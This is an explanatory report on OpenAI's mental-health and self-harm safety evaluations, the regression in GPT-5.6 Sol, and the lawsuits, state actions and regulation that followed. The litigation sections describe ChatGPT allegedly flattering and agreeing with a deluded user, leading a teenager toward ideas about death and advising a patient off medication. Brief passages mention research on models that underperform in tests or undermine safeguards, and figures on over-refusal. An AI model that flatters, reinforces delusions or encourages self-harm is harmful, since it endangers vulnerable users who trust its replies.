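For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also used a method it calls deployment simulation. The new model rewrites the last reply in recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, and the results are labeled automatically. Because the method samples ordinary conversations, it can estimate how often a model will break the rules in everyday use. OpenAI predicted that replies breaking its mental-health policy would fall by about 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.03% of replies to 0.02%. The dynamic test, which works quite differently, also showed an improvement in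 this area.

The absolute rates are harder to accept. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of all messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the two figures covered the same kind of conversation, there would be more bad replies than messages showing these signs. The mismatch may arise because the mental-health policy now covers more than psychosis and mania, because people who use the reasoning models differ from other users, or because the automatic labels include many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and treats the change between models as the more useful result.

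### The August 2026 release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, and with a new default model for users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. The accompanying system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares the new models with several versions of the old one. It also includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, which OpenAI had not published before.

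| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | Emotional reliance, under 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
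| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.927 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on every test in the table than the June update, the model people were using at the time. OpenAI reported that only the fall on self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901, was statistically significant, meaning chance was unlikely to explain it. The share of replies that broke the rules on that test tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

In a test conversation with 20 replies, a score of 0.901 means an average of about two violating replies, compared with fewer than one for the June model. The number of conversations affected depends on how the failures are spread. If each reply carried the same independent risk, about 88% of such conversations would contain at least one violation, up from 49%. If the failures clustered completely, the model would fail throughout about one conversation in ten and behave well in the rest. A company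 would need to know which case was closer to the truth to fix the problem, but OpenAI publishes only the overall score.

Self-harm scores barely moved (0.937 to 0.934) on the older tests, which use stored conversations. The regression appeared only in the dynamic tests, where the model carries on a whole conversation with a simulated user. This is the best evidence so far that the dynamic tests were worth adding, since the card would otherwise have shown no problem with self-harm.

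OpenAI treated the drops on emotional reliance as insignificant, both on the dynamic test (0.989 to 0.961) and on the one for teenagers (0.937 to 0.921). The drops may still be real, since a small test can miss a real change. On the dynamic test, the share of bad replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. GPT-5.5 Instant had shown a similar drop when it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant three months earlier, and OpenAI had called that one insignificant too. Two drops of about the same size, each at the launch of a new model, are harder to dismiss as chance than one. The May update brought the score back up after the first drop, but users had the weaker model until then.

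The under-18 test is stricter than the adult one. With users who OpenAI knows or believes to be minors, the model should not join in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage them to turn to parents, teachers or other people they trust. The six under-18 categories also include eating disorders, on which the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808 between the June and August models, but OpenAI says it saw no statistically significant differences on these tests. Taken literally, that implies a very small test, because with separate samples and the usual 5% threshold, a gain of 17 points would be significant with more than about 50 conversations per model. If the emotional-reliance set were that small, its score would have to fall to around 0.81 for the change to be significant.

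OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. But the August update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for choosing how much effort the model puts into a reply, and the scores do not measure how the model behaves at higher settings.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI acknowledged the self-harm regression and released the model. It explained that it had seen no increase in undesired replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the tests and the experiments gave different results.

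There is a reasonable case for this decision. The dynamic tests are deliberately hard and leave out ChatGPT's filters, so a worse score does not necessarily mean that more users come to harm. Holding back GPT-5.6 Sol would also have denied people a model that made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's tests and scored 54.0, up from 38.4, on the kind of medical questions clinicians ask.

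Live experiments, however, are poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI had explained in November 2025 that undesired replies are so uncommon, and A/B tests so small, that the results have wide error bars. Suppose that each version of a model answers a million messages and that 500 of them show signs of suicidal thinking, which matches OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.05%. If the old model handles 2% of those badly and the new one 3%, they give ten and 15 bad replies. Chance alone often produces a gap of five, so OpenAI could easily miss a 50% increase in bad replies. It would probably notice a tripling like the one in its simulated conversations, so the experiments are still some evidence, but it published neither their size nor their margin of error.

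OpenAI had made the same argument in May, when it said that it had seen no increase in undesired replies during online experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant and would investigate why its tests had given different results. In its comments on the August results, it repeated the promise almost word for word and did not say what the first investigation had found.

OpenAI could also have released the new model for ordinary questions and sent conversations about self-harm to the June version. In November 2025 it had said it might route conversations to safer models if live measurements looked bad. It doesn't mention this option in its comments on the August regression.

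OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the next flagship model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests and all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into the model's main post-training. It also renamed the not_unsafe score "safe", which sounds like a stronger claim, although the test still checks only whether replies break OpenAI's policies.

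Digital Trends reported that self-harm scores rose from 86% for an earlier model to roughly 99% for the latest ones. The 86% matches the 0.856 that GPT-5.6 Sol received in July, the lowest self-harm score in that month's table. If OpenAI used that model for comparison, much of the improvement is a recovery, because GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.977.

### Whether a bad score can stop a release

OpenAI says in its 2026 cards that it runs these tests without the surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it has not published a pass mark for any of them. The scores of released models only set an upper limit on any fixed minimum. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking with a score of 0.684 on the original mental-health test, so a fixed minimum for that test could be no higher than 0.684. For self-harm in simulated conversations, it could be no higher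 than 0.856.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August even though it was significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. In May 2025, the company had listed questions about suicide alongside the safety tests that could block a launch. The August release shows that doing clearly worse than the previous model in this area does not automatically block a launch.

The GPT-5.4 card comes closest to stating a consequence for a bad result. In it, OpenAI wrote that if its estimates from everyday conversations had shown a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories, it would have investigated further and updated its assessment "more cautiously". The statement does not commit OpenAI to any delay.

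OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has formal levels and consequences, but it doesn't track these hazards. The Preparedness chapter of the August card covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The July card adds two research categories, on models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine safeguards. The framework concerns new capabilities that could cause severe harm, but a chatbot needs no new capability to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, so the framework is an awkward place for hazards that come from how a model treats vulnerable people.

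OpenAI has written rules that can stop work over other hazards. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally, it had to go through what OpenAI calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which check whether a model respects the limits people set for it. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. It does not describe its tests for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm as blocking.

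The tests may have held a model back without outsiders knowing, since system cards cover only the models that OpenAI released. For example, an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored 0.7 on self-harm and gone back for more training. GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose from 0.852 in the May version to 0.967 in the June version, which suggests that OpenAI does work on its weak results. A fixed pass mark, such as a rule against releasing any model that scores below 0.95, would also give a company a reason to keep its test easy.

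OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o suggests that these hazards can affect its decisions without a formal rule. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, after 21 months, officially because few people still used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

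The same article describes the weakness of relying on judgement. An internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the warning because they prioritised engagement. A rule that OpenAI had set and published in advance would have been harder to override. Instead of setting a single pass mark, OpenAI could commit to routing sensitive conversations to the older model whenever a new one does significantly worse, until a further update closes the gap.

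### Whether a passing reply helps

Even a perfect score would not show whether the replies helped anyone. Suppose a man writes that he has hardly slept since his divorce and that his colleagues have begun to talk about him in code. One reply expresses sympathy and suggests seeing a professional. Another asks how long this has been going on, whether he feels safe tonight and who could stay with him, and gently offers other explanations for the conversations at work. A test that counts violations would pass both replies and give them the same score.

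In *GPT 5.5*, his review of that model's system card, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the card's tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities. He would like all the large AI developers to run every test that any one of them runs. This would especially help with mental health, because OpenAI compares its models' scores only with each other. A score of 0.961 on emotional reliance would mean more if readers knew how Claude or Gemini did with the same simulated users.

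With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a comparison of how safely a model handles harmful requests and how helpful it is with legitimate ones. It reported that Astra did better on both. Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. Measuring both safety and helpfulness makes it harder for a model to look safe by refusing too much, but OpenAI did not report separate results for people in distress.

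OpenAI introduced a broader test, MentalHealthBench, on 23 September 2026. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it wrote that most evaluations in this field had focused on emergencies and judged success by broad, predefined criteria, which left a gap in understanding how models handle the full range of mental-health conversations. The mental-health test that OpenAI added in October 2025 fits that description.

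*OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, describes the new benchmark, which contains 1,215 synthetic conversations written to resemble general patterns of use. The people in them are adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians. Of the conversations, 53.5% are not acute and 28.3% are emergencies. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed the result. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

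For the man who had hardly slept, the experts might give a reply eight points for asking whether he is safe, five for suggesting someone who could stay with him, and minus nine for agreeing that his colleagues speak in code. The brief, sympathetic reply would avoid the penalty but earn few points, and the fuller one would earn most of them.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI's researchers found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and judge how urgent a situation was. This is consistent with the weakness in the not_unsafe tests, because a model can comply with every rule without asking the man any questions.

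OpenAI wrote MentalHealthBench, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, and Diario TI cautions that the scores are not an independent clinical validation. The criteria measure whether clinicians would approve of a reply. This is more informative than a list of violations, but it does not show whether anyone felt or did better afterwards. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. None of the eight kinds of criteria that Diario TI lists covers dependence on the chatbot, so the dynamic test remains the main published measure of emotional reliance in adults.

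The newest system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, dated 7 October 2026, has sections on MentalHealthBench, the dynamic tests and the under-18 tests. OpenAI now has several ways to measure how its models treat people in distress, two years after it first named emotional reliance as a risk and one year after it began testing for that risk.

Outside testers have reached mixed conclusions. According to Digital Trends, the non-profit research lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less prone to reinforce users' possible delusions or foster dependence on the chatbot. This finding supports OpenAI's claim of long-term progress, even though Sol had scored below its immediate predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. The day after the October card came out, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the teen version of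 ChatGPT extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

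## What courts, regulators and other developers did next

### The California cases

On 6 November 2025, ten days after OpenAI announced its new tests, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against the company and Sam Altman in California. Relatives of people who died by suicide, the youngest aged 17, brought four of the suits. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over delusions that they blame on ChatGPT.

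In a memorandum of 14 November, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), their lawyers asked for one judge to handle these suits together with the Raines'. They argued that all eight suits concerned GPT-4o and deaths or injuries from April 2025 onwards. In the four death cases they also claimed negligence per se, which the Raines had not. Under this doctrine, breaking a protective law can itself count as negligence, and the lawyers relied on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

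The lawyers described the harm in all eight cases, including Adam Raine's, as "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis. His parents' original complaint describes dependence and suicidal thoughts, not delusions. A common label helps to show that cases raise the same questions, which a California court looks for before coordinating them. Each plaintiff will still have to prove their own injury.

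Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 for what had become twelve cases. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared work before trial, such as demands for documents and disputes over whether the claims are valid, and each family can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which had sued over the killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, opposed it. Murphy did not record their reasons, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before the seven, and the order paused every case until a new judge took over. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13, probably because it includes one case that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

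In March, the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, approved an initial batch of ten cases for coordination as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431 (Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026)). The court was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, nearly a year after the Raines sued. That month, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member committee, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

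The pace of the litigation matters to outsiders because plaintiffs can demand records that OpenAI has never published, such as any showing whether a bad score on emotional reliance ever delayed a model's release. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company staff and search terabytes of data.

In another suit, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, and its partners filed four more suits, which they expected to join the coordinated cases (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Mariah Hill, who had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who had wanted a reliable source of information, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them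 psychotic. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.

The fourth suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT in January whether Stoicism was a cult. They allege that over three months it led him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted his parents.

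If the account is accurate, the case could be harder for OpenAI to answer than the earlier ones. The company had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the March conversation must have involved a newer model released under the new tests. The family also says the boy was healthy and had used ChatGPT only occasionally before January, which does not fit the usual picture of emotional reliance or psychosis. A test that grades each reply separately could miss an argument, built up over many replies, that life is not worth living.

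### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, while designing it to keep people talking. It says that ChatGPT's memory, flattery and use of "I" build dependence, and that OpenAI profits from the extra data and subscriptions.

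Florida's main example is Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. ChatGPT allegedly told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had called for trend data, examined Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Florida cites the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab to corroborate a study of teenagers who felt addicted to AI companions, but the trial studied adults, and its findings on heavy use do not establish cause and effect. The state also says ChatGPT's free version has no way to check users' ages, but does not mention the stricter rules OpenAI applies to users it believes are minors. Its criticism of parental controls is stronger, because they do nothing unless a parent's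 and child's accounts are linked.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, collecting children's data without proper consent, and rushing from one model to the next without enough testing. Several of these arguments resemble those in the states' case against Meta over social media, which was settled in August.

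A family suing over a death has to connect ChatGPT to that death, but a state suing over deceptive marketing can concentrate on whether OpenAI's claims would mislead its customers. A lawyer could ask, for example, why OpenAI renamed its not_unsafe score "safe", although few consumers read system cards.

### What OpenAI knew and whom it had to warn

California law generally requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers that it knew about or that the science of the time could have revealed. OpenAI's acknowledgments of the hazards therefore help to show when it knew of them. It named emotional reliance as a possible risk in August 2024, before any of the injuries in the first eight suits. It made its first public admission about delusions a year later, so plaintiffs who became delusional in the spring of 2025 will need internal records, or other evidence available at the time, to show that the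 company should have known of the danger.

For injuries after October 2025, plaintiffs will find it easy to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks, but they may find it harder to prove that the company was careless, because by then it could point to its tests, its work with clinicians and its alerts to parents.

Florida alleges that OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. OpenAI can answer that it described emotional reliance in a system card and later estimated how many users were affected. But someone who signs up for help with chemistry homework is unlikely to read a system card, so its warning is of little use to them if they become at risk. A plain notice in the app, shown after several hours of intimate conversation, might reach them in time.

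A separate question is whether OpenAI must alert someone else when a particular user is in danger. Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, psychotherapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. No such rule clearly applies to a company whose software serves hundreds of millions of strangers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, the company asked the federal court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

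That argument is weaker when a user has asked outright about suicide. OpenAI already runs a system that detects such messages and notifies linked parents or a trusted contact. This makes it harder for the company to claim that alerts are impractical, though it does not oblige the company to offer them to every user. The arguments against a general duty to send alerts concern privacy and error. Many families would receive false alarms, and some teenagers would stop confiding in anything that might report to their parents.

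### Whether ChatGPT is a defective product

The strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product, but OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state chose to examine each feature separately.

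The nearest precedent for chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a Florida teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for the claims about specific design features. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. These were early rulings on whether the case could continue, and they do not bind a California state court.

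AI companies may also rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. The law applies more clearly to a website that hosts users' posts than to a chatbot that writes its own replies.

Another possible defence is that nobody designs a chatbot's individual sentences. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that generative AI is opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. That makes it hard to trace a harmful reply to a line of code. The plaintiffs, however, mostly attack choices that people made, such as switching memory on by default or rewarding replies that users liked. OpenAI showed that such choices can be reversed when it withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025.

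Plaintiffs can try to show that a design is defective by arguing that a safer one was feasible. OpenAI's October 2025 update looks like strong evidence for that argument, because within two months the company produced a version of the same model that did far better on its mental-health test. OpenAI could reply that the test exaggerates the improvement, and that the update depended on clinical work nobody had done when GPT-4o came out.

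Whether a jury may consider the update depends partly on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. California normally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs could lose both their strict liability claims and the easiest way to present OpenAI's improvements to a jury.

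### How the two sides use OpenAI's figures

The lawyers for the seven families did not use OpenAI's October 2025 prevalence estimates in their memorandum 18 days later, although the estimates seem useful to plaintiffs. They cited academic articles and the number of ChatGPT's weekly users, including 67.7 million in the United States. Applying OpenAI's percentages to that figure would have given about 47,000 Americans a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 102,000 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Florida likewise relies on outside studies and individual tragedies in its chapters on ChatGPT's dangers.

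The estimates help show that OpenAI knew how many people might need a warning. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, and the company could use the same percentages to argue that such conversations are rare.

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over advice from GPT-4o that allegedly led her to stop taking her medication. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a New York Times review that found she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. In its public defence, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was no longer available and that newer ones were better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy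 Patient off Medication* appeared.

This defence may help OpenAI resist an order to change ChatGPT, since it can say it has already done so. It helps less on liability, because saying that newer models do better raises the question of why OpenAI kept offering the older one. Wan died around 12 February 2026, a day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o and more than three months after it published evidence that a newer model handled mental-health crises better. Her case concerns medication advice, which is a different hazard, so it tests OpenAI's general caution about GPT-4o more than its work on emotional reliance.

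### The FTC inquiry and California's SB 243

Lawsuits reach only the companies that someone sues, and companies that keep few records fare better in them. Regulators can put the same questions to every company. On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

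The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release, especially on children. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve chatbot characters, inform users and parents about risks, and handle personal data. OpenAI received these questions more than six weeks before it published its estimates and announced its new tests. The questions may have influenced the timing as much as the Raine suit did, although OpenAI had promised the benchmarks before it received the questions or was sued. The companies report to the FTC, not the public, so the orders alone did not give outsiders figures to compare.

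California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish some information. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but its memory and conversational style arguably bring it within that definition. The law exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but that exemption does not obviously cover ChatGPT.

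As signed, the law requires an operator to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses to deal with suicidal thoughts

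People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The annual count will be public but hard to interpret. A rise in referrals from 100,000 to 200,000 could mean that more users were in crisis, that the chatbot had become better at noticing them, or that it had started sending hotline numbers to people who were only sad. The count doesn't cover what the chatbot wrote after a referral, which is where the Raines say ChatGPT failed. SB 243 also does not require companies to measure emotional reliance, delusions or mania, so OpenAI was already publishing more than the law requires on the two hazards it added to its tests in October 2025.

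### What other developers test and publish

Anthropic's approach is the closest to OpenAI's. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. It also reported large reductions in sycophancy and in encouragement of users' delusions. These tests cover many of the same problems as OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks, but the companies use different conversations, graders and standards, so Claude's 86% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.901 can't be compared to tell which chatbot is safer. Anthropic's researchers have studied dependence mostly in real use, including in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations.

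Google gave less detail when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its model card reported changes of a few per cent in general safety measures compared with the previous Gemini model, but included no separate score for emotional dependence or delusions.

Character.AI instead stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its own AI characters while it built a new version. Such restrictions can protect teenagers without the company having to define unhealthy attachment, provided it can tell how old its users are. They don't protect adults such as Brooks and Madden, and they would suit ChatGPT poorly because many teenagers use it mainly for schoolwork.
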